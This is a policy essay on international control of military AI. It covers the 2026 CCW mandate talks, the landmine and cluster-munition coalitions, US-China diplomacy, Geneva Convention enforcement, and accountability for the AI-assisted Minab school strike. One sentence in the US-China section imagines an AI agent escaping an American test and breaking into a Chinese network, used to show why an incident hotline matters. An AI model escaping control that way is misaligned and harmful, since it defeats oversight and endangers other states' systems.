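In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol, which is what the CCW calls the separate agreements on particular weapons attached to it. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) sets out the plan: 25 days of talks during 2027, with a draft protocol ready by that year's annual meeting. The seven left the actual prohibitions to the negotiators. (Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his accounts are the most detailed available.)

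On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee in November, circulated a slower version with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states voted to urge the CCW to move to negotiations. Nine abstained. The five that voted against were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

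The figure of 163 overstates the support for a treaty, because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Halfway through the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even the lowest count gives supporters a very large majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot adopt a treaty there.

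Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was over observers' rights. Diplomats had expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, such as the European Union, speak, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reports.

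When delegates did turn to the mandate, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the wording through the final days:

1. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, the sign that states dispute a phrase. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
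2. On Friday afternoon delegates were looking at a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night the supporters gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.
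5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States accepted that version early on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The change of verb probably matters less than the other losses, although it attracted most of the attention. In 2019 the General Assembly voted, on Russia's initiative, to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the convention five years later. Unlike that committee, the CCW's experts do not know whether they are writing a treaty, and they no longer have an instruction to prohibit anything.

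Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. He expects the next two years to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, though she conceded that it could be viewed less favorably. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) was encouraged that a protocol is still possible and the mandate is short.

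Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It must have been especially disappointed, because in August it and the UN Secretary-General had jointly described the conference as "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

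How much harm two more years of waiting will do depends partly on whether autonomous weapons are already in use, which is hard to establish. Activists say that armies have used drones that strike independently in a few places, and press reports have linked such weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine. But at a press conference in August, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had used a weapon that targets people without human intervention, according to Swissinfo's Burkhalter.

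### How one state can block

Consensus in the CCW means that no party formally objects, so a single party can block agreement at any stage: over the agenda, the mandate, the text, or whether the text will be binding. The November decision preserves all of these opportunities to object, because the experts must also develop the instrument by consensus.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others write one and stayed out. They probably resisted one because a protocol also affects states that don't join it. Journalists, allies and courts can use it as a standard for judging every state, and it may in time become customary law. India's concern about stigma supports this explanation. Blocking a text in the CCW denies that standard the authority of a forum to which all the major military powers belong.

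Panama had suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties require a conference on a new protocol, so that a single objector could not stop talks from starting. The conference would still have to agree on a text, however, and CCW parties have always done so by consensus.

Consensus forums sometimes succeed in banning weapons. CCW parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them. But they have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, when they agreed on one covering unexploded munitions left behind after wars. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to act outside the CCW. Governments have done this twice when CCW parties did not agree to ban a weapon.

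### How coalitions banned landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even friendly delegations by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Delegates worked on an Austrian draft in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and finished the text in Oslo in September 1997.

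Norway used the same method a decade later to seek a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to start negotiations on a ban, the Norwegian government called its own conference. In February 2007, 46 states declared in Oslo that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

| | Ottawa process | Oslo process |
|---|---|---|
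| Weapon | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
| Shared goal | A total ban | A ban on those that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians |
| Deadline | December 1997 | End of 2008 |
| Final negotiation | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| If consensus failed | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote |
| States signing at the ceremony | 122 | 94 |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |

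Both processes began with the shared goal of a ban, and governments had to endorse a political declaration supporting it before they could take a full part in the final conference. Others could observe but not vote. Delegates therefore argued about how to ban the weapon rather than whether to ban it, whereas the CCW has spent most of its talks on autonomous weapons debating whether to have a ban.

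The deadline was set before the text was written, so a government that wanted to delay had to do it in public, with a signing ceremony already scheduled. The possibility of a vote then weakened any government that had endorsed the declaration without meaning it. The delegates in Dublin never voted, but each knew that a lone objector would lose, so they had a reason to compromise.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a civil society coalition, helped draft the treaty, lobbied governments, and attended the negotiations as an observer. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize a few weeks after the text was complete. Survivors of mine explosions also attended the meetings, which made it awkward for diplomats to discuss the military usefulness of mines in the abstract.

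The United States tested the method in Oslo by asking for an exception for the Korean peninsula, permission to keep certain mines that protect anti-tank mines, a delay, and a right to withdraw during a war. Any one of these demands could have held up the treaty in the CCW, but in Oslo the other states refused them. The Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted a ban without the United States. The United States, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia did not sign it, and all six later stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

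Coalitions can weaken their own rules, too. Many of the states in Dublin were allies of the United States and expected to fight alongside it, so they secured an article that allows their forces to join operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. An autonomous weapons treaty that included most of NATO would probably need a similar article.

### Copying the method for AI

The case for copying these processes is strongest for autonomous weapons. Around a hundred governments already support binding rules, and they have the CCW's rolling text, including the paragraphs that the United States and Russia removed. The ICRC and an experienced campaign support them. A coalition could set a date, admit only states that accept a ban on weapons that target people, and make decisions by vote. Such a treaty might also influence countries that never join, as supporters of the landmine ban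 argue.

States can also take a treaty blocked in a consensus forum to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly's 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons received 122 votes in favour, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

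Opponents of the coalition route object that the countries developing the weapons would stay out. Some of these opponents want a treaty themselves. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, arguing that splitting them would deepen divisions when states most need common rules. South Korea wanted all the major states inside the process, and Japan preferred to keep it where the major players already are. India opposed any parallel set of rules.

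Their objection has more force for autonomous weapons than it had for mines. Landmines were an old, cheap weapon that most armies could do without. Armies expect to rely more and more on autonomy, and a state that renounces it might face an enemy that has not. A treaty between Austria, Mexico and New Zealand would not reduce that risk. But the objecting states can also block a CCW protocol, so the alternative to a treaty without them may be no treaty.

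A better reason not to give up on the CCW too soon is that it might restrict countries that refuse to join a stricter treaty. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have limited cluster munitions without banning them. About fifty states blocked it, largely because they thought it would undermine the Oslo treaty, which banned the weapons. The protocol might have restricted the countries that had refused to join the ban and held most of the world's stockpiles. Supporters of the ban had good reason to worry that a weaker treaty would make the weapons respectable again, but the main owners ended up accepting no new limit.

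The coalition method looks much weaker for limiting the training of frontier AI. Even if a hundred other countries promised not to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training runs would continue in the United States and China. The main exception would be a coalition that included countries on which chip-making depends, such as the Netherlands, because its members might be able to refuse equipment to outsiders. But they would be refusing it to their closest ally or their largest customers, and few governments would do that for a treaty so uncertain to succeed.

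### Washington and Beijing

Great powers can move quickly once they want the same thing. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after years of fruitless talks in larger forums. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than a hundred states signed it within months. The three powers could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left such tests legal and carried out many more. France and China refused to join and later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

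An AI version would have to begin with the United States and China, whose public positions differ. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralise control of AI. The American objection goes beyond weapons, because a global regulator could slow American companies and would be run partly by governments that Washington distrusts. China argues for a central role for the UN, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would also give it more influence over rules that American firms have so far largely written for themselves. Neither country has offered to limit the models it trains.

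The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline lets one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, which could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese network. It does not limit weapons. The test-ban treaty followed within two months of the 1963 agreement, but the hotline did not necessarily cause it.

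In November, the same month American diplomats resisted binding rules in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said that both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks.

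The three versions would make quite different treaties. Bessent's covers only the armed forces, while China's covers all AI, including a company's research models. Trump's could mean nearly anything. Even Bessent's version doesn't define how closely a human must be involved, which negotiators in Geneva have argued about for years. An officer who releases a thousand drones over a city and then stops monitoring them would still count as involved in the decision.

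Washington's positions in Geneva and Shenzhen can be reconciled, because the American government accepts human responsibility as a principle but resists turning it into law that others can enforce or interpret. This allows a bilateral understanding but leaves little room for a protocol. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this modest promise. Until the two governments publish a common text on military AI, other states cannot tell what the Shenzhen understanding forbids or whether anyone has broken it.

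### Principles without a treaty

When governments cannot agree on law, they often try a declaration, because they expect it to be easier to sign and think it may lead to a firmer agreement. The main attempt to do this for military AI is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the ICRC cited it as evidence of an appetite for political action. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use.

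Support has since declined. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number of countries endorsed a more practical "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States declined. The texts had become more specific, which may explain part of the fall. But the REAIM texts were not binding, so these refusals suggest that the great powers object to more than binding commitments.

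On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law. Des Browne would put the law first, which would at least let Britain show other countries a rule it already follows.

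The G20 has far fewer members than the CCW, and they include the United States, China, Russia and India. They could discuss civilian AI and frontier models, which the CCW cannot do. But the G20 also works by consensus, so Burnham will need the agreement of the same governments that could not accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva. G20 declarations are also not binding.

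## How the Geneva Conventions are enforced

The Geneva Conventions impose binding duties on their parties, which no declaration on AI can do. But the Conventions created no inspectorate or court. They leave enforcement mostly to the parties, with some help from neutral states and the Red Cross, and a state suspected of violations can usually refuse that help.

### What each state must do itself

Common Article 1, which opens all four Conventions, commits states to respect the treaty and to "ensure respect" for it in all circumstances. A government must at least control its own forces. The ICRC interprets the article as also requiring states to use whatever influence they have over others that break the rules. The United States rejects this as a legal duty, though it says it often uses its influence this way as a matter of policy.

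The duty applies at all times, but breaching it has no automatic consequences. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, advised that every party to the Fourth Convention had to ensure that Israel complied with it in the occupied Palestinian territory, but left the parties to decide how. In April 2024 the court declined to order Germany to stop supplying arms to Israel, but reminded all states of their obligations when they send weapons to a country at war. Parties can also meet to discuss a particular conflict. Switzerland, the treaties' depositary, called a meeting on the occupied territories for March 2025 but cancelled it the day before because the parties disagreed too much.

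States must also teach the rules to their armed forces, in peace and war (Article 47 of the First Convention, 48 of the Second, 127 of the Third and 144 of the Fourth). Additional Protocol I requires states to provide legal advisers for commanders (Article 82) and requires commanders to ensure that their troops know the law (Article 87). Most armies write the law into their manuals and rules of engagement.

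Training is in constant use and may well be the most effective part of the enforcement system, but nobody can count the violations it prevents. Its failures are easier to find. In 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and the army's own inquiry found that they had received poor instruction in the Geneva Conventions. No outside body reviews the manuals or observes the lessons. A new rule on AI could enter this system quickly, since an army would only have to change its manual and courses, but other states would have to trust that it had done so.

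### Protecting powers, the Red Cross and the fact-finding commission

The drafters of the 1949 Conventions expected neutral states to do most of the monitoring. Under Article 8 of the first three Conventions and Article 9 of the Fourth, each side in a war works through a protecting power, a neutral state that looks after its interests, visits its captured soldiers and passes on complaints. Switzerland did this for some 35 states in the Second World War. The system starts only when both enemies and the neutral state agree, and since 1949 they have done so in about five wars, most recently the Falklands War of 1982. Governments often deny that they are at war or refuse to deal with an enemy they do not recognise, and no rule compels them to accept a proposed protecting power.

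The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has taken over much of the work of monitoring compliance. Article 126 of the Third Convention and Article 143 of the Fourth let its delegates visit every place where a state holds prisoners of war or interned civilians, and talk to them without witnesses. The state may refuse only for imperative military necessity, and only temporarily. The ICRC's position is weaker in a civil war, because common Article 3 only allows it to offer its services.

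After a visit, ICRC delegates report confidentially to the detaining authorities. The ICRC goes public only if serious violations continue, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims. Its staff do not testify in court, and the rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC) protect their right not to. Confidentiality gets delegates into prisons that would shut out a human rights group, but it also means that a government has little to fear from ignoring them. In 2003, delegates repeatedly warned American commanders about the abuse of prisoners in Iraq. The abuse at Abu Ghraib prison continued, and the army opened its criminal investigation in January 2004 after a soldier handed in photographs. The ICRC's report became public only because someone leaked it.

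States also break the duty to admit the ICRC. It has not had full access to prisoners in the war between Russia and Ukraine. After October 2023, Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees, and Hamas did not let the ICRC visit the hostages.

Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created a commission of fifteen independent experts who can investigate alleged grave breaches. It can act without new consent only if both the accusing and the accused state have accepted its authority in advance. About seventy states have done so, but the United States has not, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The commission cannot publish its findings unless all parties to the conflict agree.

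The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission opened in 1991 but had no case until 2017, when the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked it to examine the death of a paramedic whose vehicle had hit a mine in eastern Ukraine. In 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity turned to the commission, which offered its services to the American and Afghan governments, but neither accepted.

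### The duty to prosecute or extradite

The Conventions' strictest rules cover grave breaches, which include wilful killing, torture and taking hostages. Under Articles 49, 50, 129 and 146 of the four Conventions respectively, every party must make these acts crimes in its own law. It must also search for suspects and either try them or hand them to another party that has a good case. These duties apply regardless of the suspect's nationality or where the crime took place, so a Danish court can try a Bosnian for a grave breach committed in Bosnia.

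A Danish court did that in 1994, when it sentenced Refik Sarić to eight years for beating fellow prisoners in a Croat-run camp. Such trials were almost unknown for the first four decades of the Conventions and are still rare. The suspect has to turn up in a country whose prosecutors have the evidence, the money and the government's support. In 1993 Belgium passed a very broad law, and complaints against foreign leaders soon followed. Belgium repealed the law in 2003 after the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, hinted that NATO's headquarters might have to leave Brussels.

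The duty also has a gap that matters a great deal for AI. It covers only wars between states, and for civilians the 1949 text mainly protects people "in the hands of" the enemy, such as detainees and the inhabitants of occupied land. It usually does not cover a missile attack on a town in enemy territory. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I closed this gap by making it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully, or to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will do excessive harm. States outside the protocol may still prosecute such attacks as war crimes under customary law, but they do not have to.

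### International courts

The ICJ judges only states, and only those that have consented in some form. The Geneva Conventions have no clause that sends disputes to it, so a wronged state needs another basis for jurisdiction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo could sue Uganda because both had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general. The court found in 2005 that Ugandan troops had killed and tortured civilians, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. But a powerful state can refuse to obey a ruling. In 1986 the court held that the United States had encouraged rebels in Nicaragua to violate humanitarian law by giving them a manual on guerrilla warfare. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

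Criminal courts try individuals. The Security Council set up a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, which indicted 161 people, accounted for all of them and sentenced about 90. Its record shows how much international courts can do when great powers want them to succeed and can pressure the states that shelter suspects.

The permanent ICC opened in 2002 and has about 120 member states. It can act when a crime takes place on a member's territory, when the suspect is a member's citizen, or when the Security Council refers a situation. Even then, it can act only if national courts are unable or unwilling to deal with the case. It has convicted about ten people of war crimes or crimes against humanity in 24 years. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members.

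The International Criminal Court has no police force and relies on its member states to make arrests. In 2024 it issued warrants for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid (Sergeev, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*). President Putin, who was also under a warrant from the court, visited Mongolia that year. The Mongolian government did not arrest him, although it was obliged to as a member of the court.

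### The meeting that states would not hold

The Geneva Conventions have no regular meeting at which parties discuss how well they are keeping the rules, although most arms control treaties do. Switzerland and the ICRC spent four years consulting governments about creating one. Under the mild proposal that had emerged by December 2015, states would meet regularly and report on their own practice, attendance would be voluntary, and nobody would single out a country or a conflict.

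Governments at that month's International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent could not agree even to this. Some feared that the meetings would become political trials regardless of the rules. They settled for more talks, which ended without agreement before the next conference, in 2019.

The ICRC then turned to work that needs no consensus. It has encouraged governments to set up national committees on humanitarian law and to publish voluntary reports, as Britain did in 2019. In September 2024 it launched a global initiative with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa to raise political support for the law. Working groups drafted recommendations on subjects such as hospitals, naval warfare and digital technology. The initiative is open to all states, and its recommendations are not binding.

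States had accepted the Geneva rules for 66 years and still would not add a voluntary discussion of whether they were complying. This suggests that monitoring clauses would be hard to add to an AI treaty later.

### Whether joining the treaties changes behaviour

The two best-known statistical studies of whether these rules work seem to conflict. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side intentionally killed in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. It compared states that had joined the Hague or Geneva treaties with states that had not, allowing for strategy, war aims, type of government, relative strength and the length of the war, and found that members did not kill fewer civilians. The result held for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined, and when the two world wars were excluded. Strategy mattered much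 more than membership, and states killed more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars of conquest.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that law does have some effect, mainly through reciprocity. His data, which Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, describe, take each pair of enemies in the interstate wars of the twentieth century and grade each side on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians and poison gas. The grade combines how serious the violations were with how often they happened. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports the grades for 947 cases with direct evidence:

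| Level of compliance | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Full: no reported violations | 41% |
| High: minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 32% |
| Low: frequent major violations | 21% |
| None: the state ignored the standard | 6% |

Enemies tended to behave alike. In 1,066 comparisons, the two sides had the same grade 580 times, and their grades differed by more than one level only 76 times. When both had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's response to the other's conduct was 28% to 162% stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Among democracies, those that had ratified complied better. For other governments, ratification made little difference beyond the extra deterrence when both sides had ratified.

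The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Before allowing for other factors, Morrow also found almost no difference between states that had ratified and states that had not. After doing so, he found an effect that works through fear of retaliation, which is weakest for civilians because they can rarely hit back. Of the issues he studied, compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians and best on chemical and biological weapons. Valentino and his co-authors looked only at civilians, so they tested the law where, on Morrow's theory, it should have the least effect.

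Morrow's explanation for the ranking is also useful for AI. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a villager against orders, and the enemy cannot tell whether he acted alone or on a new policy. Soldiers can use gas only if commanders issue it, so its use clearly shows the government's decision. Commanders would also have to issue autonomous weapons, which makes a ban on possessing or deploying them look promising. A rule that a human must supervise each attack looks less promising, because the enemy can see the explosion but not whether an operator supervised it. A software fault might look like a deliberate atrocity and provoke one in return.

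The measurements differ too. Articles of War's *Quantifying Compliance* (2024) explains that a count of intentional killings misses unintended but unlawful deaths, such as those caused by an attacker who failed to take precautions. It also misses injuries and may include some lawful killings. Morrow's grades cover more of the law but depend on historians having noticed the violations.

Later work has not settled the argument. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in a war. Morrow likewise found the worst record among democracies that had not ratified, though about a third of that effect comes from aerial bombing, which no treaty in force covered. Prorok and Appel (2014) reused the data on civilian deaths for 80 wars and found more restraint among states with close ties to democracies that might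 punish them. Bussmann and Schneider (2016), cited in *Articles of War*, found that the ICRC's engagement did little to reduce deliberate killing of civilians in 72 countries between 1989 and 2004.

In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, the lawyer Chilton doubts that the theory will explain future wars as well as it explains past ones. The theory treats ratification as a signal of a state's intentions, but a signature from the 1950s reveals little about today's government, and almost every state has now ratified the 1949 Conventions. Most wars are also now internal, and Morrow's data leave those out.

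Chilton illustrates the theory with German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of western prisoners and 57% of Soviet prisoners died. The western powers had ratified the prisoner-of-war treaty and the Soviet Union had not. The death rates fit the theory, but the Nazis would probably have killed enormous numbers of Soviet prisoners because of their racial policy even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaty.

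### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Suppose a colonel sends an armed drone to patrol a valley at night and attack armoured vehicles without further orders. The drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills thirty farm workers.

If the colonel knew the drone would attack buses and sent it anyway, a court could treat the strike much like any other deliberate attack on civilians. If tests had shown the drone to be reliable and he had good reason to think the road was empty of civilians, he has probably committed no crime. The case is hard if he had read a warning about buses and took the risk.

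In the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Article 30 of the ICC's statute is stricter, generally requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A colonel who thought a drone would make a mistake one time in fifty would have a good defence at the ICC.

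Command responsibility does not solve this. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the ICC's statute hold superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Sergeev considers this a strong starting point for autonomous weapons. But a drone is not a subordinate and cannot form a criminal intention, so prosecutors must first find a person who committed a crime. His main example is the Shahed-136 drones that Russia launched at Ukrainian power stations. These drones mostly fly to coordinates that a person has entered, so a person chose the target, which makes the case easier than the colonel's.

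A case becomes harder to prosecute the further back it reaches into a weapon's development. An engineer may have written the faulty code years before the war, for a customer she never met. Suppliers can still be guilty. In 1946 a British military court condemned two men to death for selling poison gas to the SS, knowing it would kill prisoners. Such knowledge would be rare in a software company, and the ICC cannot try companies. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, warned in 2013 of a "responsibility vacuum" if nobody understood the whole system well enough to be at fault.

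A state's liability is much easier to establish because it does not usually depend on anyone's intent. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and a 1907 Hague rule make a warring state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and require it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The state remains responsible even if a contractor wrote the software. Victims must still show a violation, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, because a lawful attack can also kill civilians by accident.

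Private AI companies are mostly outside this rule. The UN's International Law Commission said in 2001 that a state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies that exercise government authority, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company that runs a targeting system on an army's orders may fall into one of these groups, but one that trains a frontier model for sale does not, even if the state licensed its data centre. Other rules may still apply. Specialists at the Cleveland Experts Meetings pointed out that a technology firm's staff normally have civilian protection but lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities, and that the firm's property can become a lawful target.

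An AI treaty would therefore have to require governments to control their companies, and the grave-breach articles offer a model. Each state could promise to make a forbidden training run a crime and to try or extradite the executives responsible. A numerical compute limit, such as the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP, would make the offence easier to prove, because prosecutors will often fail if they must show that an executive meant to build a dangerous system.

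### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children.

President Trump blamed Iran. Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public (2026)). After 120 days, the government had not directly accepted blame or released any findings (Associated Press (2026)). According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the investigating general submitted a first version of the findings in April and Central Command, which ran the war, has held it since.

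AI played a part in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other technical systems had caused the mistake. It added that Anthropic's Claude, which works with Maven to pick out points of interest, does not directly create targets.

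How far AI caused this strike is still disputed. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as factors. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, but its title overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. But three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's own targeting platform to recheck old intelligence. They did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them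 may have been unable to keep up.

On this evidence, Minab looks like a failure by people who trusted old data and used software that let them work too fast. It was probably not an autonomous attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike would have satisfied the principle of human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks.

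The families can use almost none of the Geneva enforcement mechanisms. The children were in their own country and not in American hands, so the 1949 duty on grave breaches does not cover their deaths. The 1977 protocol would cover an indiscriminate attack if the attacker had the necessary knowledge, but neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it. The fact-finding commission would need both countries' consent. Neither country belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept its jurisdiction for the war, but this might expose Iran's own officials to prosecution, since the UN mission accuses them of crimes against humanity (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The United States could veto a Security Council referral.

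The Human Rights Council created the UN mission in 2022, well before the war, and the mission is not part of the Geneva system. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Washington did not answer its three letters. A criminal court would need stronger proof and would have to establish what particular officers knew. After Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people and charged none, arguing that an unintended attack was not a war crime. The United States could make the same argument about Minab, although the ignored warnings, if the reports are accurate, would weaken it.

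Compensation may be more realistic. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Iran sued at the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The United States has since withdrawn from one of the treaties on which Iran based its case.

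Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More checking could well prevent a similar mistake, but while the investigation stays secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the new procedures address what went wrong.

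## Weapons bans without inspectors: gas, germs, lasers and mines

Weapons treaties often provide for even less oversight than the Geneva Conventions. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% provide for no oversight. States have complied with some of these agreements anyway.

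A government might refrain from using a banned weapon for four reasons. It may fear retaliation in kind, doubt that the weapon is useful, or face objections from its own legislators, voters and veterans. Its leaders and officers may also find the weapon shameful, or expect others to, which writers on arms control call stigma. A treaty can strengthen any of these motives, but it can also get credit for restraint that would have happened without it.

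### Gas

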